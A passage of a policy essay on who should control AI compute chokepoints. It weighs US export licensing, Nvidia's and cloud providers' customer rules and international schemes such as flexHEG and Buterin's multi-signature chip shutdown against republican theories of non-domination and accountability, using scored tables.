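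Capture would also mean that incumbents had written the rules for their own benefit, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version of the wait before any law requires it. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. An incumbent seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. But Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader.

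Amodei also supports three bills on chip exports, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. These bills would bind Chinese laboratories and foreign data-centre owners but place no requirements on Anthropic. The plan's domestic rules could well leave power less concentrated than an open race would, but the export bills would almost certainly widen the gap between American companies and the rest. Amodei intends this, since he insists in the essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

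## Whether avoiding individual surveillance is the right test

Supporters of compute controls often recommend them because they don't require watching individuals. US export licensing passes that test, as does Nvidia's reported limit on its cloud partners' Chinese customers. The screening that Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to do would mostly pass too. But the test doesn't distinguish the rules BIS publishes from a limit Nvidia reportedly never wrote down. It is therefore incomplete, although it gets more right than critics of compute controls tend to admit.

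### In favour of the test

Monitoring people reveals far more about them than refusing a company's chip order does. Sastry and colleagues point out that people now conduct much of their economic, political, cultural and medical life through computers. An office that monitored personal computers could therefore learn who was ill and who was organising a protest. A company may lose a lot of money when BIS refuses its order, but its employees keep most of their privacy.

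Surveillance can also prevent people from correcting other abuses. A government that could read everyone's messages might have found the officials who leaked Nvidia's emails about Megaspeed before the story appeared. Mass surveillance is also harder to repeal than bad chip rules when the government is watching the people who campaign against it.

The test is easy to apply to a proposal, too. Anyone can read a bill and see whether it puts monitoring software on private laptops, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether a licensing office is "accountable". The gap between large and small users is also wide at present. Sastry and colleagues expect that identity checks on direct buyers of very large amounts of cloud computing would cost consumers almost no privacy. (It is harder to check what a government does in practice, as the secret use of SWIFT's records showed.)

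Companies can defend themselves in ways most people cannot. Xiaomi got off a Pentagon blacklist within four months, chip companies helped stop the AI Diffusion Rule, and Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Defense Department. This argument is much weaker for a small Singaporean chip designer that a foundry turns away, since it has no lobbyists and no official decision to appeal.

Accountability can't make up for failing the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes an imaginary community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, but always by commonly known rules that leave no room for whim. Most people would not want to live there. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would also be a bad place to live, even if honest judges supervised every camera. That is a good reason to make the test a minimum requirement, at least short of the catastrophes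 Bostrom has in mind, but a regime that passes may still be unacceptable.

### The doorkeeper

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought a choice is free when all its doors are open, including those the chooser does not want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. People can still go where they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control and counts it as a loss of freedom even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door. For him, freedom is non-domination, which requires that no one hold such control.

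German buyers of AI chips are in roughly this position. They do not ordinarily need a US licence, but Washington could start requiring one. Joseph Priestley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, made this point in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies. He argued that if the English could compel the colonists to pay one penny, they could compel them to pay their last.

A common objection, which may go back to William Paley in 1785, is that non-domination is just an obscure name for a low risk of interference. On this view, German buyers have little to complain about if Washington will almost certainly never block their chips. Republican theorists reply that it matters how the risk came to be low. A buyer can reduce its risk by keeping the gatekeeper happy, which is itself a burden. Malaysia's quick compliance with the November rule may be an example. Figures on refused licences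 would not capture this, and they also leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a gatekeeper has little power.

Pettit's theory protects only basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement, changing jobs and trading under accepted property rules. One condition for a basic liberty is that everybody must be able to exercise it at the same time. Renting 50,000 H100s fails that condition, because other laboratories can't use the same chips. A laboratory that cannot get enough compute for a giant training run has therefore not lost a basic liberty. People who need AI to earn a living or to publish their views would have a better complaint, and restrictions on large chip purchases can affect them too.

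Pettit applies the theory to relations between countries in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, arguing that no people should live under the domination of other states, international agencies or multinational corporations. On this account, Brazil can object to needing US permission to import chips for a public supercomputer, whether or not the US grants it. Pettit allows this objection only to states that represent their people. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes that limit, arguing that dominating an unrepresentative state also means dominating its people. The disagreement matters because China is the main target of US chip controls. The Chinese government probably has no valid objection under Pettit's view, but the Chinese people do under the other. A strong enough security reason might still outweigh their objection.

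Not every official with discretion is a master in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the Federal Reserve, which has wide discretion but does not dominate anyone as long as it has to answer for how it pursues publicly known goals. Republicans disagree about what makes power acceptable. Some think it is enough that known rules, procedures or goals reliably control it, while others think the people subject to it must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her, he is following her instructions. If BIS followed its published rules to the letter, it would satisfy those who require only known rules. But its power over Malaysia would still differ from Bob's over Andrea, because Malaysia never gave BIS that power.

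### Answering to the right people

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold a power-holder to accepted standards, judge whether it has met them, and penalise it if it has not. They distinguish two views of who should have this right. On the delegation view, it belongs to the people who entrusted the power, and on the participation view, it belongs to the people whom the power affects.

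BIS answers to the President and Congress, and Nvidia's managers answer to its shareholders, so both are accountable on the delegation view. Neither has to answer to a data-centre owner in Johor. An American official and a Malaysian operator can therefore honestly disagree about whether the licensing system is accountable. Within a democracy, elections usually make officials accountable both to the people who give them power and to the people their decisions affect. But foreigners do not vote in American elections, and Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic states are biased against non-citizens.

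They also found that much-criticised organisations such as the World Bank face stronger constraints than most companies or powerful states, because member governments supervise them and control much of their money. Powerful democracies answer to foreigners mainly through their reputation and the opinion of other governments. Companies answer abroad mainly through their reputation and their markets, which constrain well-known consumer brands more than others. ASML and TSMC sell to other companies, so it is hard to imagine a consumer boycott of either. If this 2005 survey still holds, the compute chokepoints are mostly controlled by the kinds of organisation that outsiders find hardest to hold to account.

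Giving a vote to everyone affected would not work either. Grant and Keohane note that this principle would let anyone who buys petrol take part in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. AI affects nearly everyone, so the practical choice is a narrower group, such as the companies and countries that a rule directly binds.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when an international body has the right to rule, meaning that people have reason to respect its rules even if they dislike a particular one. They argue that state consent is not enough, partly because a weak state may join the World Trade Organization only to avoid the harm of staying out. Malaysia's quick compliance is poor evidence of consent for the same reason.

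Their own standard requires an institution to avoid persistently violating basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and live up to its own procedures and goals. The International Monetary Fund's lending in the 1990s raises doubts about the last requirement, because the fund systematically relaxed its conditions for countries with powerful patrons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's suspension of its Affiliates Rule during a trade truce raises a similar doubt.

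Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets this standard, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to justify its most important policies in public and release the information that critics need. If a seller won't let a mechanic examine a used car, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with it, and Buchanan and Keohane would treat a secretive institution the same way. They wrote about bodies that states had created by agreement. A national office or a company that makes rules for foreigners has less consent behind it, so expecting less of it would be odd.

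### Eight conditions for a gatekeeper

These arguments and the record of the existing gatekeepers suggest eight conditions in addition to the ban on individual surveillance. The table lists them alongside the guardrails that Sastry and colleagues recommend for compute controls.

| Condition | Abuse it guards against | Nearest guardrail in Sastry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Using power over dangerous AI to win other disputes | Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing, and control only what penalties after the event could not deal with |
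| Published reasons | Pretexts | Public reports on the regulator's activities |
| Notice and appeal | Mistakes that the customer gets no chance to correct | Notice of new rules and time to comment |
| Independent review | A gatekeeper judging its own decisions | Judicial review and inspectors general |
| Separation of screening from competition | Refusing rivals and favouring partners | None |
| Rules that bind the gatekeeper | Exemptions for the gatekeeper and its friends | None |
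| A say for those affected | Putting the costs on people who cannot vote the gatekeeper out | Advisory boards and consumer advocates, within one country |
| Expiry dates | Controls that outlast their purpose | Review at least once a year |

Another proposed guardrail, privacy-protecting technology, is relevant to the surveillance test. Future hardware might, for example, report only a single bit of information showing whether a computation complied with the rules.

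The two empty rows matter because Sastry and colleagues mostly set out to protect the public from a careless or overbearing regulator. Elsewhere they write that cloud companies should not decide who gets access, but they worry that the companies would be too generous because they want the business. A cloud company with its own AI laboratory is tempted to be too restrictive when the customer is a rival.

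An expiry date is also a stronger check than an annual review. A control stays in force if a busy agency skips its review, but it ends on its expiry date unless the agency argues for it again. An expiry date can end a useful control by accident, so the term should be fairly long, perhaps three years, with annual reviews in between.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws another idea from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries and irrigation systems run by their users. The lasting ones tended to have penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. A cloud company could similarly reduce a customer's capacity for a minor breach instead of cutting it off, though it could also quietly hurt a rival this way. In Ostrom's communities, most of the people affected by the rules could help change them, which is much easier for farmers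 who share a canal than for the world's chip buyers.

None of the eight conditions covers whether a gate makes anyone safer. That question has to come first, as it does in Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that institutions provide benefits. A licensing office with perfect procedures that never stopped anything dangerous would only burden applicants.

### Scoring three gates

The next table shows whether each gate meets each condition as of December 2026, with 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. The cloud column covers what providers do now under their contracts and the November rule, not the fuller proposal by Heim and colleagues.

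| Condition | US licensing | Nvidia's customer rules | Screening by clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual surveillance | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes |
| Limited scope | 1: published thresholds, but officials bargain with the controls | 0: the cap covers harmless uses too | 1: the law covers large Chinese customers, but contracts can go further |
| Published reasons | 1: for rules, not for licences | 0: the cap is unwritten | 1: published terms, but no duty to explain a refusal |
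| Notice and appeal | 1: appeals go to the head of BIS | 0: no known appeal | 1: some notice by contract, no appeal |
| Independent review | 0: courts hardly review decisions | 1: antitrust law applies | 1: customers can sue |
| Separation from competition | 1: BIS sells no chips, but the government earns money from some sales | 0: Nvidia sells the chips and finances some buyers | 0: the largest providers build rival models |
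| Rules bind the gatekeeper | 0: American companies escape the five-country licence | 0: the cap covers partners, not Nvidia's own sales | 0: no outsider screens the provider's own laboratory |
| A say for those affected | 1: comments, but only after the rule takes effect | 0 | 0 |
| Expiry dates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Reasonable people could disagree by a point on many of these scores, so the gap between licensing and the cloud providers means little. A more robust finding is that no gate fully meets any condition, even though all three pass or nearly pass the surveillance test.

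Nvidia's score in the table is a bit harsh because it doesn't count pressure from customers, which Grant and Keohane treat as a form of accountability. Such pressure reportedly helped make Nvidia pause some of the deals in which it wanted to approve tenants.

Adding up the scores treats all eight conditions as equally important, which they probably aren't. For Pettit, people are more dominated the more easily and safely someone else can interfere with them. An office that risks nothing by ignoring its own published rules can still interfere at will, so the 0 for independent review seems the most serious mark against US licensing. Congress could improve the system without new technology. Limiting chip rules to three years, giving a written reason for every decision and publishing it later, and allowing appeals to a judge would raise the total from 5 to 11. Exempting American companies less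 often would be politically much harder.

Cloud providers would gain a few points if Congress adopted the formal rules and appeals that Heim and colleagues ask for. They would still score 0 on separation from competition unless someone else made the decisions.

### Secrecy and speed

Officials can't always explain why they refused a sale. If BIS revealed that it had identified a front company from an intercepted phone call, the next front company would be more careful. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, for example when negotiators who bargain in public take more aggressive positions to impress their audience. They therefore ask for a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency", so the gatekeeper must show why a particular secret is necessary.

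Security probably doesn't justify much of what BIS keeps confidential. BIS could publish how many chip licences it refused each year, for which countries and after how long, without exposing any source. A refused applicant could see the unclassified evidence, as the court required in the Ralls case, and a reviewer with a security clearance could see the rest. In a few cases the public would still have to trust that reviewer. Nvidia has no intelligence sources to protect, so security is a poor reason for it to leave a rule unwritten.

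The other worry is delay. Suppose BIS had to allow 60 days for comments, 30 days for other departments and 45 days for an appeal before it could stop a shipment. The chips could be running in a data centre long before the 135 days were up. BIS could instead stop the shipment at once and go through the same steps afterwards, but then the customer would bear the delay. A time limit would help, such as a rule that a stop lapses after 30 days unless an independent reviewer confirms it.

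Most of the eight conditions would not slow a decision. Congress or BIS can settle scope, expiry dates and exemptions when it writes a rule. Accountability, in Grant and Keohane's sense, always operates after the fact, though the prospect of a penalty can deter abuse beforehand. BIS already follows this order when it takes comments on a rule that is in force. But nobody outside BIS can make it act on the comments, and it was slow even to consider those on the Affiliates Rule.

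Slow approval in advance may still be right for the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards. Few laboratories can afford the largest runs, so an office with enough staff could examine each one properly. Using the same procedure for a shipment of 100 chips would waste time.

### From companies to people

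Rules about companies can also require information about people. Ansari describes customer checks that would cover a company's real owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Cloud providers would then hold files on named people even though their customers are companies. Those files might cover only a few directors at a firm with 5,000 employees, but they would cover everyone at a two-person start-up.

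Preventing evasion also increases the need to identify customers. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at data or code. This requires little personal information if the customer uses only one provider. But to catch a customer who splits a training run among several, someone has to find out whether accounts at different providers belong to the same person.

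Lower thresholds would have a bigger effect. Sastry and colleagues note that the 2023 US reporting rule set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. An H100 running at 34 per cent of its maximum speed would need about 82,500 hours to perform 10²³ operations. A hundred of them could do it in about five weeks, for $165,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A university department or a wealthy individual could afford that.

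Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about policing ever more people applies here. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds a year, a threshold that followed it would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²³ in a little over six years. Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to someone one day training a model on many linked gaming chips, though it was not feasible when they wrote. They would leave consumer hardware alone and accept that governments may then need other tools, but a government that has spent years building a control system may prefer to extend it.

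Limits on running models would lead to monitoring of individuals sooner than limits on training them would. A training run has one customer, usually a company, but a trained model may have millions of users. BIS already wants to restrict how Chinese companies run advanced models. If a government tried to stop particular people from using them, the provider would have to identify its users.

Legal limits on the records would help in all these cases. Congress could forbid other agencies to use compute records for anything except enforcing the compute rules, and set a deadline for providers to delete them. It would have to do this before the collection starts, because agencies find new uses for large stores of records, as they did with SWIFT's.

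## Shared international control as a remedy

BIS answers to American voters, but its rules also affect Malaysians and Brazilians, who have no vote in American elections. One remedy is for several states or international bodies to share control of compute, so that none can act alone. Governments have tried shared control with nuclear technology and Cold War exports, and the main proposals for AI chips borrow from both.

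### Inspectors on the nuclear model

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, because America's friends had most of the votes. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

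The Baruch Plan, the 1946 U.S. proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States would have kept its nuclear lead until the controls were fully in place, and the Soviet Union would have been outvoted in the meantime. A U.S. plan to put AI chips under international control would meet the same suspicion today, since American companies own most of the chips.

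The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a narrower job. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material and installing seals and cameras. If something is wrong, the agency's 35-member board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Those five are also the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and they accept inspections only voluntarily.

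Ansari summarises a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The proposal also includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, domestic rules tied to compute, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build the most advanced AI. The partnership could reproduce the treaty's division between a few privileged states and everyone else.

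An inspectorate for chips would start by counting the AI chips that leave each foundry, then match them with the chips in declared data centres and look for any that are missing. Heat and electricity use can reveal a large undeclared site, although Ansari notes that nobody has published how often detection by power use raises false alarms. Inspectors would also have to check the chips for tampering. Ansari thinks they should aim for evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals provide, because no chip will withstand every attack by a government.

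Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a government slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The chance would be about 10 per cent for 100 chips and over 99 per cent for 5,000. The sample would therefore probably expose an attempt to train a leading model in secret, which takes many thousands of chips, but it would almost always miss a single doctored device, which may be enough to smuggle a finished model out.

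The IAEA's record also shows the limits of checking declarations. In the 1980s Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the agency learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Clubs of exporters

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a group of Western allies, eventually 17, that restricted exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Its members had no treaty, but they agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any exception for a sale needed every other member's approval. This rule restrained the smaller members more than the United States, which bypassed them in the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline.

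Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Each member decides on its own export licences, so no member can block another's sale. Changing the shared lists takes consensus, so Russia has been able to hold up additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology outside the arrangement, alongside like-minded countries.

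In CoCom a single objection kept the embargo in place, whereas in Wassenaar it keeps new technology off the control list. CoCom had no members from the bloc it targeted, which made agreement easier but gave the embargoed countries no say.

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a club that could begin much as CoCom did but would offer outsiders more. Members would make three commitments. They would regulate the most advanced AI in their own countries to prevent catastrophes. They would share its benefits, especially with poorer members, through cash or subsidised access to models or computing capacity. And they would work together to keep dangerous AI from non-members, partly by restricting chips and cloud computing.

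O'Keefe thinks states are too protective of their sovereignty to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would instead negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws. The central organisation would send inspectors, members would assess one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find lapses. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to leading chips.

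The club would still control access, but most states could join by accepting the rules, and O'Keefe wants procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". O'Keefe leaves open how those procedures would work. They are the hard part, because the penalty of expulsion depends on the same few powerful members. The club could expel Malaysia, but expelling the United States would cut the club off from Nvidia.

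Benefit-sharing creates another difficulty. Members who receive chips or model weights they can keep can leave the club with them, but benefits that can be withdrawn give the members who provide them another means of pressure. O'Keefe also worries that governments would be lenient towards their own leading companies, and says that China would seriously weaken the scheme if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. China has moved some way towards such an industry since 2024, though Huawei's output is still small.

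### Chips that need several signatures

Both kinds of institution rely on governments keeping their commitments. Some engineers would rather build the agreement into the chips, so that no single party can change the rules.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called flexHEG. The AI chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a smaller chip, the guarantee processor, and all data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor. This processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the model. Trying to open the case erases the secret keys. The processor can also enforce rules, and would stop the AI chip if its owner didn't install a new version of the rules about every three months.

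The processor accepts only rules that the required parties have signed. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, these parties are a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, who must all sign any change. That makes it hard to pass a rule for one country's political benefit. But as the current rules neared expiry, an approver could also refuse to sign anything and demand concessions to keep the world's AI chips from shutting down. So Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the old rules.

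The extension has a loophole. After all the approvers agree on stricter rules, enough of them could secretly sign an extension of the old ones for use in their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest several partial fixes, including signing devices that will not sign two conflicting versions.

Another option is a voting system in which a change needs k of n votes. A state then needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one vote too few.) If a change needs 7 of 10 votes, for example, a state needs 4 votes to block it, because the other 7 votes are enough to overrule a state with 3. Each major state would probably insist on enough votes for a veto, since the others could otherwise vote to slow down the type of chip it mainly uses.

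Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a simpler design in *d/acc* (2025). He puts legal liability first and offers the hardware scheme in case stronger measures are needed. Every new industrial AI chip would contain a module that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign once a week. The same three signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not practically switch off one customer's chips while leaving another's running.

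Buterin's scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and he expects it to stay exempt because a weekly connection would be a nuisance. He objects to export controls because they assume "we trust our side, but not the other side". His scheme would stop American chips along with Chinese ones and would make it hard to exempt armies.

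It would not work at once, because chips already in use have no such module. If every new chip had one from a certain date and the world's stock kept tripling each year, chips with the module would make up 90 per cent of the stock after about 2.1 years and 99 per cent after 4.2. Buterin also regards it as a stopgap, because he expects a laptop to be able to do within about five years what now takes a supercomputer.

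### The arithmetic of shared keys

Under k-of-n authorisation, an action needs approval from at least k of n key holders. This protects against abuse, but can also stop the holders from doing something they should.

If each of three holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of backing an abusive act, the act passes under a two-of-three rule 2.8 per cent of the time. This is the sum of the chance that exactly two back it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent) and the chance that all three do (0.1³ = 0.1 per cent). If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a justified act and all three must sign, the act fails 27.1 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³).

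| Approval needed from | Abusive act passes | Justified act fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring all three signatures makes abuse a hundred times less likely than with a single holder, but justified acts fail nearly three times as often. Requiring two of three signatures makes both abuse and failed justified acts less likely than with a single holder, and requiring three of five reduces both further.

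Requiring unanimous signatures makes a shutdown easier if the signatures keep chips running, and harder if they authorise the shutdown. In Buterin's scheme they keep the chips running, so any one of the three bodies can shut down the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature. If each body independently has a 10 per cent chance of making the wrong decision, a wrongful shutdown happens 27.1 per cent of the time and a justified one fails 0.1 per cent of the time. Aarne and Petrie describe the reverse arrangement for chip licences, in which a signature from any one of several major states keeps a chip running. With three such states and the same error rate, a wrongful shutdown would happen 0.1 per cent of the time, but a justified one would fail 27.1 per cent of the time.

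Buterin's version makes sense for someone who thinks that failing to stop a dangerous AI would be far worse than stopping a harmless one. It is less attractive to a hospital that uses AI every day. It also gives a bargaining advantage to whoever would suffer least from a shutdown, because that party can most credibly threaten one.

A shutdown could also happen by accident. Suppose each of the three bodies missed its weekly signature once in a thousand weeks because of a computer failure or a strike. If all three signatures were required, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent. If any two were enough, it would be roughly 1 in 6,400. A grace period of a few weeks would remove most of the risk but would delay an emergency stop by the same few weeks.

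### Holders with the same patron

These percentages assume that the holders decide independently. If two of the three always follow the same government, that government alone controls a two-of-three system, and an abusive act passes 10 per cent of the time, as with a single holder. A three-of-three system is safer because the third holder must still agree, but the chance of an abusive act passing rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

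Occasional pressure does nearly as much damage. Suppose the three holders are usually independent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a common patron pressures them all and they give in. An abusive act then passes a three-of-three system about 5.1 per cent of the time, roughly fifty times the rate in the table. Adding holders who depend on the same patron would hardly lower that figure.

Finding independent holders for compute would be difficult. The obvious candidates are the states where the chokepoints are: the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Dutch government has adopted many of the controls that Washington wanted. International organisations also rely on large funders. The United States is assessed 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and about a quarter of the IAEA's. China's share of the UN budget has grown to about 20 per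 cent, so a UN body might at least face pressure from both countries.

A US–China arrangement such as Plan A comes closest to having independent holders, because each country would gladly expose the other. But the two could agree on terms that benefit them both and harm everyone else. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a veto if they could agree on how to use it.

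### Keys and factories

A state that controls a chip factory could bypass the keys by ordering the factory to leave out the guarantee processor or to build chips that accept only that state's signature. The old rules would still apply to existing chips, but in a market where the stock of chips triples every year, those chips would soon be a minority.

Governments do take control of chipmakers. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by halting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers ran short. The Dutch suspended their order that November. Both governments relied on having part of the company in their territory, the headquarters in the Netherlands and the packaging plant in China, and neither needed a cryptographic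 key.

The Nexperia dispute suggests that a spread-out supply chain restrains states better than shared keys do. No state can yet make leading chips on its own, and Aarne and Petrie point out that governments could deliberately keep it that way. A state that left the agreement would then need months or years to replace what it had lost, which would give the others time to react. But the United States is bringing chip factories home, and China is trying to replace every foreign supplier.

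A state might also break the rules without seizing anything. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a government that secretly finds a flaw in the guarantee processor, removes the restrictions on its own chips, and then refuses to sign any update for everyone else's. The shared rules would then restrict only its rivals. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what states are doing would probably be more stable than one that enforces rules through the chips. If verification exposes cheating, the other states can drop their own restrictions the same day. A verification-only agreement also adds little to anyone's power to cut others off, so it largely avoids the objection that controls concentrate power.

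Aarne and Petrie estimate with a simple model when a state would gain by cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to it, winning the AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win, cheating pays when

W × (1 − c) × q > 1

With W at 1.5 and c at 10 per cent, a state would need a better than 74 per cent chance of winning to gain from cheating. With W at 2, it would need only 56 per cent. So the agreement holds if governments mainly want to avoid losing, but is fragile if they think winning would make them dominant. The model also assumes that being beaten by a rival is no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit understates the temptation to cheat.

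### Where diplomacy stands

The largest international group concerned with the chip supply chain shares very little control. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. According to the Washington think tank ITIF, seven countries signed its declaration at the launch and 25 had signed by August 2026. The EU joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan among the early participants, but only as a guest.

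Pax Silica is non-binding. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that members get access to shared investment opportunities and that the United States encourages them to coordinate their export controls. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) praises the group for bringing Israel and Qatar into one framework. In mid-November ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

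Singapore's experience shows that membership brings little influence. It was one of the seven founding signatories, yet BIS included it among the five countries in its November licence rule.

Members may not be free to join other groups either. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, joined Pax Silica in June and then China's rival framework. In August Reuters reported on a draft American letter telling the 35 countries that had signed a looser statement on AI to choose: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter was still a draft when Stanciuc described it. If Washington enforced that position, smaller states could no longer play two suppliers against each other.

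The United Nations includes both sides but controls no chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports may inform governments but not prescribe policy, and the panel does not cover military AI. The United States opposed even this limited step, voting with Paraguay against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, which passed 117 to 2. Shared control would require the United States, which has the most power to give up, to accept much more.

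### Scoring Buterin's design

Buterin's scheme is the clearest test of whether sharing control of a chokepoint makes that control legitimate, because it shares control completely and allows no favouritism. The table shows how the scheme, assuming it works as described, scores on the eight conditions used earlier for American licensing, Nvidia and the cloud companies.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
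|---|---|---|
| No individual surveillance | Passes | The chips receive signatures and need not report on users |
| Limited scope | 1 | Covers only industrial hardware, but a shutdown stops harmless work too |
| Published reasons | 0 | A body can withhold its signature without explaining |
| Notice and appeal | 0 | At most a week's warning and no appeal |
| Independent review | 0 | Any one body can stop the chips and nobody can overrule it |
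| Separation from competition | 2 | The bodies sell no AI and cannot single out a customer |
| Rules bind the gatekeeper | 2 | Chips in the bodies' member states stop as well |
| A say for those affected | 1 | Depends on which bodies hold the keys |
| Expiry dates | 0 | The signatures expire, but the need for them does not |
| Total out of 16 | 6 | |

American licensing scored 5, almost the same total as Buterin's scheme, but their strengths differ. Buterin's scheme does best on separation from competition and on binding the gatekeeper, where licensing got one point out of four. It does worst on procedure. A treaty could largely fix that by making each body publish its reasons, letting the other two overrule a refusal after a few days, and ending the scheme after ten years unless members renewed it. The override would lower the risk of a wrongful shutdown, but it would also let two bodies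 with the same patron restart the chips.

The score for giving people a say is the least certain. If the three bodies were the Security Council, NATO and the World Health Organization, Brazil would have a permanent vote only in the World Health Organization, while the United States would have a veto in the Security Council and great influence in NATO. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* notes that in the lasting commons Elinor Ostrom studied, the monitors were either users themselves or accountable to the users. Member states could come close to that by electing the keyholders and being able to remove them, though Buterin's proposal does not address this.
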